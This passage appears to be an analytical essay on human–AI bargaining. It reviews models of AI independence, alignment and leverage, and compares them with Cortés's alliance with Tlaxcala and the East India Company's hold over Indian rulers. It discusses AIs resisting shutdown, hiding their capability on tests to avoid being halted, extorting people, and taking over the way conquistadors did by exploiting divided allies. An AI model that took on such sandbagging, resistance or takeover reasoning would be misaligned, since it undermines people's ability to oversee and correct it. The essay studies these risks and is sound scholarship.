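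Goldstein's proposals address these causes. To reduce disagreement about the odds, he suggests better tests of capabilities that matter in war, research into how models work internally, wargames, and AI systems that analyse information more like people do. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict AI systems' ability to improve one another. To make a war easier to limit, he suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing lists that match each human city to a cluster of AI hardware. He also favours trade between humans and AIs, and a place for AIs in democratic politics.

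The cap on capabilities addresses the commitment problem most directly, but rivalry makes it hard to carry out. Goldstein mostly treats humanity as a single party, but when humans are divided, a faction that caps its own AI may fall behind a rival that doesn't. He also suggests giving each AI a strong national identity, so that AIs are less likely to form a government of their own. This might keep an AI helper loyal to its faction, but it could also make AIs more committed to their side in conflicts between countries.

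### A peaceful bargain that leaves humans worse off

Humans could avoid a war with AI and still be left worse off by the peace terms. In the preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI. The preprint starts from the fact that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. If an AI could take land and energy from humans after talks failed, humans would accept an offer worse than what they had before AI existed.

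In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Four quantities matter most:

- θ is the AI's independence from humans, meaning the fraction of its output that it could still produce without them. It is 0 for an AI that can do nothing alone and 1 for an AI that doesn't need humans at all.
- γ is the cost humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce.
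- x_h is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.
- α is the AI's alignment, meaning the weight it gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. It runs from 0 to 1.

Humans can do as well as they did before AI with only part of the resources, because AI makes them more productive with what they hold. A share x of the resources gives them a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is their productivity. Before AI, they hold everything and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI triples s, the share that gives them the same payoff, x_h, is 1/3.

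Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans, so α is 0, and call the most it could produce 1. If it leaves humans a share x in return for their cooperation, it produces 1 − x. If talks fail, it uses all the resources but works without humans, so it produces θ and then loses γ in the conflict. It therefore accepts a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, or in other words if x is less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans are better off than before only if x is greater than x_h. Both can be true only if

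x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The right side measures human leverage. The AI would lose 1 − θ without human work, and γ is the harm humans could do to it. Mohseni proves this when γ is no greater than θ. When the inequality holds, a suitable share exists, as long as 1 − θ + γ also exceeds the minimum that keeps human labour and infrastructure running.

The table gives one invented case on each side of the line.

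| | More dependent AI | More independent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, θ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cost humans can impose, γ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Limit on the share the AI would leave humans, 1 − θ + γ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share humans need, x_h | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Human payoff at the limit (0.63 before AI) | 0.78 | 0.45 |

The more dependent AI accepts any human share between 33 and 50 per cent, and any share in that range leaves humans better off than before. Above 40 per cent, though, the AI accepts only because humans could harm it, and it would do better if there were no humans. The more independent AI accepts a human share of at most 20 per cent, which gives humans at most 71 per cent of their former payoff. Humans would still accept if a conflict would leave them with even less.

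The AI's capability doesn't appear in the inequality, because a more productive AI gains proportionately more both from a deal and from working alone. Capability matters indirectly, through γ. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, γ is 0.1 for an AI that could produce 100 units and 0.01 for one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. Humans should also preserve their ability to disrupt its work.

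When the inequality holds, a deal can benefit both sides, but an AI that bargains hard can still leave humans no better off. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values, with α and γ at zero. A deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but humans ended up better off in only 37 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In another example, where the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, humans become worse off than before when θ is only about 0.34, although the inequality allows a mutually beneficial deal until θ reaches 0.67.

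Once humans have too little leverage, only alignment can keep them above their old position. For a fully independent AI, α must be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b)

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and b is the human payoff before AI. With x_h at 1/3, this minimum is 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.998 when κ is 1,000. A more capable AI gives up more output by leaving humans their third, so it has to care more about them to do so. The exact numbers depend on the units in which we measure the two payoffs. The rise towards 1 depends on the AI having insatiable goals, and Mohseni accepts that this premise could be false.

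Competition among AIs can also put aligned ones at a disadvantage, because an AI that leaves resources to humans has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 30 per cent of their resources, while monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of what each one has. The expected penalty is 25 per cent, so misaligned AIs still grow faster. Mohseni recommends raising the expected penalty to at least the share that aligned AIs give up, and choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

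Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that AI will become independent, and notes that new tasks for people might keep appearing. If they do, θ could stay low enough for exchange to keep working.

### Stopping a transition that could benefit both sides

In a two-period version of the model, humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI after the first period and keep the deal they already have. They halt it if they expect the next deal to be worse for them.

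In Mohseni's example, the AI's output per unit of resources would rise from 2 to 100, and the productivity of resources in human hands from 3 to 10. If α is 0.8, humans hold all the resources in the first period. In the second, they would need only 30 per cent to be as well off as before. If they took slightly more and left the AI nearly 70 per cent, both sides would gain. But the AI cannot credibly promise to leave them that much once it is stronger, so humans may rationally halt, and then neither side would gain.

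Halts of this kind occurred in 65 per cent of the second-period conditions Mohseni tested when the AI had no alignment, and in 86 per cent when its alignment, α, was 0.8. Moderate alignment made them more common because it improved the first deal and so gave humans more to lose. They disappeared once α passed about 0.995. A binding commitment from the AI would also prevent them, but humans would have to obtain it while they could still halt. The terms of any later commitment would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

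Humans also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-aligned, capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests. Mohseni finds that every capable AI hides its ability if hiding it has a small enough downside and capable AIs are not too common. This is a problem for Goldstein's call for better measurement, because a test becomes less informative when a high score leads to a halt. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

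### Competition for help

Competition among AIs can raise the share that humans receive, but only up to a limit. Suppose several AIs bid for human cooperation and humans can work with only one. If humans receive a share x, the winner produces 1 − x and each loser produces θ, so the AIs raise their offers until 1 − x equals θ, which limits the human share to 1 − θ. This limit is 40 per cent when θ is 0.6, 10 per cent when θ is 0.9, and zero when the AI doesn't need humans. Two bidders are enough to reach the limit, and adding more doesn't raise it. Copies of one model, or models that one company runs, might not bid against each other.

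Competition among humans weakens their bargaining position with an AI. Suppose an AI needs data centres and any of several identical groups could supply them. If one group asks for more than its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal, another can replace it by asking for slightly less. The groups undercut one another until the chosen supplier receives only its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs the data centres. A supplier has leverage only if nobody can undercut it, as when a coalition jointly controls the input.

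Mohseni writes about human groups in general, but the result looks worse for factions fighting each other. A faction that turns the AI away may lose some of what it has, because the AI may help its rival instead. Suppose each of two factions now has 50 and would fall to 30 if the AI helped the other. Each will accept any terms that leave it with more than 30. If both can offer the AI the same chips, electricity and access, they will bid each other down towards 30. The faction that gets the AI's help may then defeat its rival and still be worse off than before, because it has to give the AI everything it gained by winning and some of what it already had.

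Each faction would keep 50 if both refused. They could also bargain with the AI jointly, but either could gain by making a separate deal, and enemies would struggle to stop each other from making one. If all their chips come from one manufacturer, that manufacturer, rather than either faction, may hold most of the leverage.

The result depends on the AI needing only one faction as a supplier. An AI that wanted every data centre would deal with both factions, and neither would have to undercut the other. A faction also keeps some leverage if it offers something its rival can't match, such as unusual data or access to a particular network, though with data it loses that leverage once it hands over a copy.

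### Whether trade and law could replace leverage

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that law could give AIs a reason to keep the peace. Under present law, an AI company can switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals only partly match the company's. This gives the AI a reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to act faster, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it if it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would also help little, because humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grow stronger, and because humans lose whatever the AI gains from it.

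In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Courts can enforce bargains of this size, although they could never enforce a general promise that neither side will destroy the other. As the trades accumulate, the value of future trade should come to exceed what either side could gain by attacking. Even if AIs surpass people at every task, people may keep a comparative advantage in some, because an AI's time could be worth more on other tasks.

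Mohseni replies that the gains from this trade disappear as the AI stops depending on humans. Comparative advantage means that θ is below 1, but humans need 1 − θ to be greater than x_h. Mohseni also quotes Salib and Goldstein, who set aside the most capable AIs because they "may simply not need anything from humans". Laws that still bound such an AI would protect people, but someone would have to enforce them, and if the enforcer were another AI, its alignment would matter too. Property rights might even make the problem arrive sooner, since an AI could invest its earnings in the robots and chip factories that would make it independent.

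*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) makes a similar case for legal rights. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals, it risks deactivation. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy and make paperclips openly. Barnett expects most AIs with unusual goals to prefer trade under such laws, and he cites Fearon's argument that differences in values alone don't cause war.

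A commenter objected that an AI will look for ways around any rule that keeps it from something it wants. An AI that could profit from a pandemic might agree not to start one in exchange for money. This would be extortion, even though both sides would prefer the deal to the pandemic, as in Fearon's settlements, and the AI could demand more soon afterward. Barnett's case is stronger if the police can catch the AI.

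Mohseni also attributes to Barnett the argument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. It might not need their labour or their land, and satisfying people who care only about consumption would take few resources. Mohseni partly agrees. If the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, humans keep their old position even when bargaining fails. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources, and it could outbid them for land, energy and materials without violence. People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI will accept correction only if it cares about them to some degree.

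### Taxation instead of theft

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic, even about a very powerful AI that gives no weight to human welfare. He argues that the worst outcome can happen only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot escape to another AI, and the AI is too short-sighted to care about future output.

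His example is an AI that wants zinc, which humans own. If humans would lose less by punishing a theft than from the theft, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes less so that they will stay. If they can't leave either, a patient AI taxes them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything produce less. For example, if it could either seize 100 units of zinc now and 20 in each later period, or collect 50 in every period, it would tax them if it valued next period's zinc at 62.5 per cent or more of this period's.

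Thompson even considers an AI that has only one chance to steal. Humans could produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to take, and offer to produce more if the AI paid in advance, which a sufficiently patient AI would do.

Mohseni doesn't discuss Thompson's article, but their arguments are largely compatible because they judge outcomes by different standards. Thompson asks whether humans avoid the worst outcome, and he accepts that their welfare falls as their position weakens. He applies the same reasoning to enslavement, where a patient owner would keep people fed and healthy enough to work. Mohseni asks whether humans are better off than before AI, and a heavily taxed population may not be.

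Thompson and Mohseni differ more over an AI that doesn't need human output. In most of Thompson's cases, the AI holds back because it wants what people will produce later, which Mohseni's model would represent as a θ below 1. The AI's patience may not protect people for long, since it also gives the AI more reason to invest in replacing them. Mohseni notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that humans could pay it not to harm them, but they would need to have something it wanted.

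### Whom institutions serve

An AI might never pursue goals of its own. The second party in Mohseni's model is then the people who control the AI, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. Mohseni reports that Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. Automation removes that reason. Mohseni compares this with the finding that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

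Kulveit and colleagues' argument also applies to the faction itself. A government that wins a war with soldiers and factory workers needs their cooperation and may have to offer them something in return. If it wins with AI, it needs them less, so its leaders can gain power over their own population as well as over the rival. The argument is less persuasive where citizens can also hold leaders to account through elections and courts, though these depend on officials whom AI could replace.

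Mohseni calculates an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that an AI needs. This group remains better off than before, even with no alignment, until θ reaches 0.92. The rest of the population already needs an alignment α of 0.81 to avoid becoming worse off when θ is 0.5. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If both groups had the controlling group's bargaining power and losses, neither would need any alignment when θ is 0.5. Mohseni therefore recommends treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety.

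## The Spaniards and Tlaxcala, 1519 to 1521 and after

The bargaining models suggest that a helper who badly needs the faction has to offer it good terms. Hernán Cortés, a Spanish captain with a few hundred men, was a helper of this kind. In September 1519 the rulers of Tlaxcala, a small state in central Mexico, accepted his help against their rival, the empire of the Mexica (or Aztecs), which surrounded them. The Mexica capital fell less than two years later, and the Tlaxcalans were both victors and subjects of the king of Spain.

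### What the three parties wanted

Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king. *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, on the website Indigenous Mexico, puts the population at about 150,000, in some 200 settlements. Cortés reported the Tlaxcalans' grievances in his second letter to the emperor Charles V, excerpted in *Cortés Meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala Chief* (Fitch 2004). They said the Mexica had hemmed them in so tightly that they had no salt or cotton cloth, but that they had preferred this to having a master.

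Cortés wanted the Mexica empire itself. In a letter in the American Historical Association's *Cortés Defends His Expedition*, he recalled promising to take its ruler, Moctezuma, dead or alive, or make him a subject of the Spanish throne. In an extract that Fitch (2004) titled *Moctezuma Sends Gold to the Spaniards*, Cortés relates that while he was still fighting the Tlaxcalans, Moctezuma's envoys offered him a yearly tribute of gold, silver, slaves and cloth and asked him not to visit.

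The Tlaxcalans and Moctezuma's people were both seeking Cortés's help, and he encouraged both sides. The Tlaxcalans warned him that Moctezuma's people were traitors. In a passage from Fitch's *Cortés Thrilled to Learn of Divisions and Conflicts in Mexico* (2004), he wrote that he was "not a little pleased" by their quarrel, since it would help him subdue them. He thanked each side privately for its advice and let each believe he trusted it more.

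### What the Tlaxcalans could know

The Tlaxcalans had already tested the Spaniards in battle. In *Xicotencatl*, the historian Ross Hassig describes how they first put a small armed party in the Spaniards' path, perhaps to see whether they would attack. When the Spaniards did, a hidden force ambushed them. In the battles that followed, Spanish guns, crossbows and horsemen held off a much larger army. The Tlaxcalans then attacked at night, when the Spaniards could not aim, but mounted lancers broke up their formations. By this time Cortés had lost more than 45 men, food and arms were running low, and his soldiers were close to mutiny. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans would eventually have defeated him.

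The Tlaxcalans made peace instead. According to Cortés, they had seen that neither force nor skill would save them, and they asked to become Charles's subjects. Hassig distrusts such accounts because the conquerors were writing to win royal rewards. He describes rulers who were at odds with one another, had won no decisive victory and faced growing losses. Xicotencatl the Younger, who commanded the army and largely governed one of the two strongest provinces for his blind father, wanted to keep fighting. His chief rival was Maxixcatl, the king of the province with the main market, and a victory would have raised Xicotencatl's standing. The kings told him four times to stop, but he gave way only after the troops of one province and of an allied city had gone home.

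The Tlaxcalans knew more about their prospective helper than most factions do. They knew how few the Spaniards were and had killed several of their horses. Hassig puts the Spanish rate of fire at a sixth of the Tlaxcalans'. But they could not know how many more Spaniards might follow, or what Cortés was writing to Charles. Lieshout expects a party to care little about another's gains when the difference in power is large. If so, the Tlaxcalans would not have seen 250 tired men as future rulers.

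### Shelter, boats and information

According to Marshall's *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, Tlaxcala gave Cortés food, porters, guides and thousands of warriors for his march on Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital. The Spaniards entered the city and took Moctezuma hostage. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica drove them out, killing many, and the survivors fled to Tlaxcala.

Xicotencatl urged the rulers not to renew the alliance, but they overruled him. The rulers were probably in their best position to bargain then, since the Spaniards had nowhere else to go. By some accounts, the rulers asked for the city of Cholula, an equal share of the spoils, a fortress in Tenochtitlan and freedom from tribute. Cortés was to deliver these things after the victory, when he would need Tlaxcala less, so the terms created a commitment problem.

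The Spaniards commanded brigantines, small warships, that other people had built. Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and anyone who cut its causeways could trap an army inside. Cortés decided to have the boats built in pieces that the Tlaxcalans could carry overland. In his third letter, which Fitch (2004) excerpts in *Cortés Constructs Brigantines as Crucial Weapon*, he describes the canal that took the boats to the lake. It was about twelve feet deep and twelve feet wide, and more than 8,000 people from Texcoco and its province worked on it each day for fifty days, a total of over 400,000 days of labour.

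Cortés got less of his information from Tlaxcala than one might expect, because he had brought his own interpreters. Malintzin, whom the Spaniards called Doña Marina, translated Nahuatl into Maya, and the Spaniard Gerónimo de Aguilar translated Maya into Spanish. The Tlaxcalans told Cortés how the Mexica ruled and whom to distrust. They also unintentionally showed him that he could play the peoples of the region against one another, and he would have kept that knowledge even if they had stopped feeding him.

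### Who depended on whom

The Spaniards depended on troops from Tlaxcala and, later, from many other states. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) reports about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors at the final siege, against 80,000 to 300,000 Mexica. Cortés himself counted more than 80,000 allies in one assault (American Historical Association, *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan*). Estimates of his original force vary much less. HistoryNet lists 508 soldiers and Indigenous Mexico lists 450, both with 100 sailors.

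| Date | Spaniards | Horses | Indigenous allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1519, landing | 450 to 508 soldiers, 100 sailors | 13 to 16 | none |
| August 1519, leaving the coast | about 300, with 150 left at Veracruz | 15 | Totonac warriors and porters, in the hundreds |
| September 1519, after fighting Tlaxcala | about 250 | about 10, all wounded | fewer than 100 warriors, about 200 porters |
| April 1521, before the siege | just over 900 | 86 | tens of thousands |
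| Summer 1521, the siege | about 1,000 | fewer than 100 | 80,000 to 200,000 |

The largest figures deserve some doubt. A state of 150,000 people would have had perhaps 40,000 adult men, so Tlaxcala could not have supplied 80,000 warriors. Cortés's total includes men from Huejotzingo, Chalco and Texcoco, and he may have exaggerated it. But even at the low end of Kokotajlo's range, the Spaniards made up little more than 1 per cent of their own side.

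The allies could leave, and many contingents went home after the Mexica captured 68 Spaniards on a causeway on 30 June 1521. Hassig finds no sign that Cortés punished them. But later chroniclers say that he had hanged Xicotencatl that spring for slipping away from camp. Cortés's letters don't mention the hanging, and Hassig finds the charge of desertion unconvincing because Xicotencatl left alone, before the fighting, and his soldiers stayed. Hassig looks for an explanation in the rivalry among Tlaxcala's rulers, who approved the execution. If the story is true, Cortés had removed Xicotencatl, the alliance's main opponent, with Tlaxcalan consent and before the Mexica were beaten.

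Tlaxcala also became easier to replace as the siege went on. *Cortés Gains More Indian Allies* (Fitch 2004) reproduces Cortés's account of how towns around the lake changed sides after seeing him win day after day. He asked them for canoes and warriors and had them build barracks for his men. The Spaniards still needed allies, but they depended less and less on any particular one. In Mohseni's model, human groups that compete to supply an AI are in the same position as these allies.

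### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo draws a lesson about AI from this story and two others. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and later ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men. Kokotajlo argues that in each case a small force with a modest advantage in technology and diplomatic skill won control of a far larger region by exploiting local conflicts. The conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves during the conquests.

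An AI would therefore not need godlike weapons or the power to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo suggests imagining "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers" instead of a war between humans and robots. The humans with advisers win, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. He adds that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

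Kokotajlo argues that technology alone was not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, and he credits the difference to the Spaniards' experience of conquest. That experience may be part of the explanation, but the local warriors would also have had no ships coming to reinforce them, and they would have belonged to some state that its neighbours already feared. The Spaniards, as a small band of outsiders, could lead a coalition whose members would not have followed one another.

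If several AIs want power, one that expects the others to overtake it might act before it is sure of winning. Cortés had a similar reason to hurry, because another Spaniard might take Mexico first. His expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Human allies could make an early attempt worth the risk for an AI, though it might still fail, as Cortés nearly did. Rivalry among helpers is useful to a faction only if the faction can choose between them. The Tlaxcalans never could, because Cortés defeated the second force on the coast and took its survivors into his army.

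### Disease, reinforcements and an indigenous war

Matthew Barnett and others objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. The order of events partly supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after Tlaxcala had joined Cortés twice, so it can't explain the alliance. It then killed leaders on both sides, including Maxixcatl and Moctezuma's successor.

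Disease is harder to set aside when explaining what happened after the victory. Smallpox was familiar in Spain, and many Spaniards were immune. Every epidemic that killed Tlaxcalans and spared Spaniards shifted the balance of power toward the Spaniards, whatever the allies had agreed. Kokotajlo correctly points out that Afonso succeeded without a plague, but Afonso was taking ports from the sea, so his success gives little evidence about how a force comes to rule the allies who host it.

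Another objection is that the fall of Tenochtitlan was largely a war among indigenous states, in which a small foreign contingent had an unusual role. Hassig rejects the Spanish picture of obedient vassals following Cortés. States joined Cortés for their own reasons, and divisions within them shaped what they did. The Mexica had made such a war likely. Fitch (2004) writes in *An Overview* that they ruled by terror and faced numerous revolts.

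This weakens the claim that a few hundred men conquered an empire, but Kokotajlo already gives much of the credit to diplomacy. Neither point explains why the Spaniards, who were 1 per cent of the winning side, ended up above their allies.

Reinforcements from overseas are a large part of the answer. Cortés told his troops before the siege that they had entered Texcoco with no more than forty horses, and that ships had since brought horses, men and arms. He had about 400 soldiers in September 1519, counting those at Veracruz. Even if all of them had survived, more than 500 of the 900 he reviewed in April 1521 must have arrived after Tlaxcala first made peace. These arrivals count against Kokotajlo's claim that the conquest was more or less complete without support from home, though it's true that Spain never sent a national army. The Tlaxcalans had accurately measured the force they faced,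 but this gave them little idea of how fast it could grow. A faction that judges an AI by its capability on the day it signs the contract could make the same mistake, since the supplier may later run many more copies or release a stronger model.

### Tlaxcala under Spanish rule

Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. Tlaxcala fared better than this suggests. According to Mexico News Daily, the alliance let Tlaxcala keep a separate identity, but its people had to accept Catholicism and pledge allegiance to the Spanish king. They kept their family names, and according to Wikipedia, their privileges included the rights to carry guns, ride horses, hold noble titles and govern their own settlements.

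The Tlaxcalans had to defend these rights repeatedly. In 1552 the town council planned to send a delegation to Charles V and commissioned a painted history of the alliance to remind him what Tlaxcala had done. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* includes a record of Tlaxcalan privileges from 1732 to 1808, when the community was still citing its services to Cortés.

Marshall describes this as careful lobbying by people whom popular history often treats as destroyed. The Crown also had practical reasons to listen. Marshall quotes the historian Charles Gibson, who noted that native government paid for itself, collected tribute and needed only a few Spanish officials. Tlaxcalans also helped extend Spanish rule to the north and south. So the Spaniards still needed them after defeating the Mexica, much as Thompson's patient AI still needs the people it taxes.

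How well the Tlaxcalans fared therefore depends on whom they are compared with. They did far better than the Mexica and escaped the blockade, but they lost heavily relative to the Spaniards and gave up the independence for which, by Cortés's account, they had gone without salt.

### How much came from helping

If the Tlaxcalans had destroyed Cortés's force in 1519 or 1520, more Spaniards would almost certainly have come. An expedition sent to arrest Cortés landed in the spring of 1520, and Spanish accounts blame it for bringing smallpox. Ships, men and disease would have reached Mexico whether or not Tlaxcala helped the Spaniards, and these probably account for most of the Spaniards' lasting dominance.

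The alliance explains why that dominance came so quickly and took the form it did. It saved Cortés twice, gave him a base close to the Mexica, and helped him show other states that joining him was safe. Above all, it destroyed the one power in the region that might have restrained the Spaniards. Before 1521 Tlaxcala could threaten to change sides, and the Mexica reportedly invited it to do so. After the victory Tlaxcala had no other side to join, and it took its complaints to the king.

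## The East India Company and Indian rulers, 1757 to 1801

Indian rulers in the eighteenth century gave their helper, the East India Company, money and later land, whereas the Tlaxcalans had given theirs food and warriors. The Company was a trading business with shareholders in London and armed settlements on the Indian coast. From 1757 it sold military help to one ruler after another and used much of the income to hire more soldiers, most of them Indian. By 1801 it held Bengal and about half of Awadh. Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, calls Bengal and Awadh the two richest regions of India.

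### Bengal, 1757 to 1765

The nawab of Bengal was nominally a governor under the Mughal emperor but in practice ruled independently. In June 1756 the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it early the next year, and the Company then joined a plot to remove the nawab. The plotters included Mir Jafar, a commander who wanted the throne, and the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who handled much of the government's money. The historian K. M. Panikkar, quoted by Roy, called what followed at Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Clive's roughly 3,000 men faced the nawab's far larger army there on 23 June 1757, but Mir Jafar kept his part of it out of the fighting.

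Mir Jafar became nawab, and his rival was soon dead. He promised the Company 10 million rupees for its losses at Calcutta and gave it the right to collect revenue from land south of the city. Its officers also received large presents. The treasury could not cover all this, so Mir Jafar began his reign in debt to the army that had put him on the throne.

In 1760, after Mir Jafar fell behind on his payments, Company officials replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. To pay for the Company's troops, Mir Qasim gave it the revenues of three districts, Burdwan, Midnapore and Chittagong. Unlike Mir Jafar's debt, which would have ended once he paid it, the districts brought in money every year. The Company could spend that money on soldiers even in a war against the nawab who had granted it.

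Mir Qasim tried to regain his independence. He moved his capital to Munger, farther from Calcutta, and trained an army on European lines. Company officials claimed that their private trade was exempt from duties, so in 1763 he removed their advantage by abolishing the duties for everyone. He lost the war that followed. He had the heads of the Jagat Seth family killed, and the Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne. Mir Qasim had reduced his dependence about as quickly as a ruler could, but the Company still had the three districts he had ceded and another candidate to replace him.

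Mir Qasim fled west to Awadh, where the nawab, Shuja-ud-Daula, and the emperor, Shah Alam II, took his side. The Company defeated them at Buxar in October 1764. In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Mir Jafar had died by then, and his son and successor became little more than a pensioner.

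Roy estimates the revenue of these provinces at £2.6 million in 1764. Revenue did not jump when the Company took over, and the famine of 1770 reversed some of the early gains, but by 1795 Bengal's revenue had reached £5.8 million.

The claimants to the throne of Bengal competed for a single helper, the East India Company, like the rival human groups in Mohseni's model. Each won the throne by giving the Company something that the next nawab could not take back.

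### How a subsidiary alliance worked

Elsewhere the Company sold its help through subsidiary alliances, in which a ruler paid for a force of Company troops stationed permanently in his territory under the Company's officers. According to the encyclopedia article *Subsidiary alliance*, the Frenchman Joseph François Dupleix had pioneered the system in southern India.

Indian rulers had good reason to buy the Company's protection. As Mughal power broke up, the Marathas and other strong armies from poorer regions demanded money from richer and weaker states. Roy describes a "market for protection" in which weak states negotiated how much to pay one army to keep worse ones away. The Company became another seller in this market, and a ruler who turned it down might have had to pay someone else.

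Broadly, the ruler paid for the Company's troops and saw less and less reason to maintain his own. When his payments fell behind, the Company asked for land whose revenue would cover them. The treaties also removed alternatives to the Company's troops. A treaty of September 1798 required the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, to dismiss the French officers in his army and accept a permanent Company force, according to Telangana360's *Hyderabad Treaty of Subsidiary Alliance* (2026).

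### Awadh's account

Awadh lay up the Ganges from the Company's provinces, between them and the Marathas. Basu (1943) writes in *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801*, a history based on the Company's records and Persian chronicles, that the Company wanted Awadh first as a buffer and then as a source of income. After Buxar, Shuja-ud-Daula paid 5 million rupees to get his throne back. The English commander-in-chief feared that he would seek revenge, so in 1768 Shuja-ud-Daula agreed to keep no more than 35,000 soldiers and to train only 10,000 of them in the English manner.

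The table follows the agreements that Basu describes from then on.

| Year | Yearly charge, in million rupees | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 2.5 per brigade, only while it served | The nawab buys two districts from the Company for 5 million |
| 1775 | 3.1 for one permanent brigade | The nawab cedes Benares and nearby districts, worth 2.3 million a year |
| 1777 | 4.9 for two brigades | The second brigade is officially temporary |
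| 1787 | 5.0 for all the Company's expenses in Awadh | The Company writes off about 2.3 million of arrears |
| 1797 | 5.7 | The nawab helps pay for two more cavalry regiments |
| 1798 | 7.6 | The nawab hands over the fort of Allahabad and control of his foreign relations |
| 1800 | over 12, once all the new troops arrive | The Company's troops replace much of the nawab's army |
| 1801 | land in place of payments | The nawab cedes about half his territory |

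At first the Company's help seemed worth the money. In 1774 Shuja-ud-Daula hired a brigade to attack the Rohillas, Afghan chiefs who ruled the neighbouring region of Rohilkhand. He agreed to pay 4 million rupees for the war on top of the monthly charge. By one chronicler's figures, the territory he took around this time raised his yearly revenue from 11.5 to 17 million rupees, enough of an increase to cover the 4 million within a year.

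Shuja-ud-Daula, the ruler of Awadh, died in January 1775, and the Company's council in Calcutta ruled that its treaty with him had ended with his death. His son, Asaf-ud-Daula, had to accept a new one. The permanent brigade and the loss of Benares together cost Awadh about 5.4 million rupees a year, almost exactly what the conquests had added. The chronicler's figures are rough, but they suggest that the Company collected most of the gain from the victory within about a year. But the Company also promised to defend Awadh against all enemies, and it kept that promise.

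The second brigade was harder to justify. In 1779 the nawab said it was expensive and useless and asked the Company to withdraw it. Warren Hastings, the governor-general, agreed in 1781 and repeated the promise in 1784, but the brigade stayed. The Company was short of money and feared both the Marathas and Tipu Sultan of Mysore. It could keep an army ready at the nawab's expense by leaving troops in Awadh.

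Company officials also charged the nawab for stores that his ministers said had never arrived, and they added the private claims of British officers to his bill. One captain, Granby Sloper, asked for payment for his regiment. When Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, asked about it, the nawab's minister smiled and said the regiment had never consisted of more than an officer or two and a few orderlies.

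Cornwallis calculated that Awadh had paid an average of 8.4 million rupees a year over the previous nine years, far more than the brigades' basic charge. A British official had estimated the nawab's net revenue in 1783 at about 14.5 million, so the Company was taking more than half of it. Cornwallis cut the demand to 5 million and rejected most private claims.

Roy gives a higher burden for the years around Cornwallis's settlement, 74 per cent of revenue, apparently because he uses a much lower estimate of what Awadh collected. He puts its revenue in 1781 at £700,000, or roughly 7 million rupees, whereas the accounts in Basu show gross revenue of over 20 million. Much of that gross sum never reached the treasury, so the true share was probably between Roy's 74 per cent and the roughly 25 per cent implied by the gross accounts.

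### The nawab's own army

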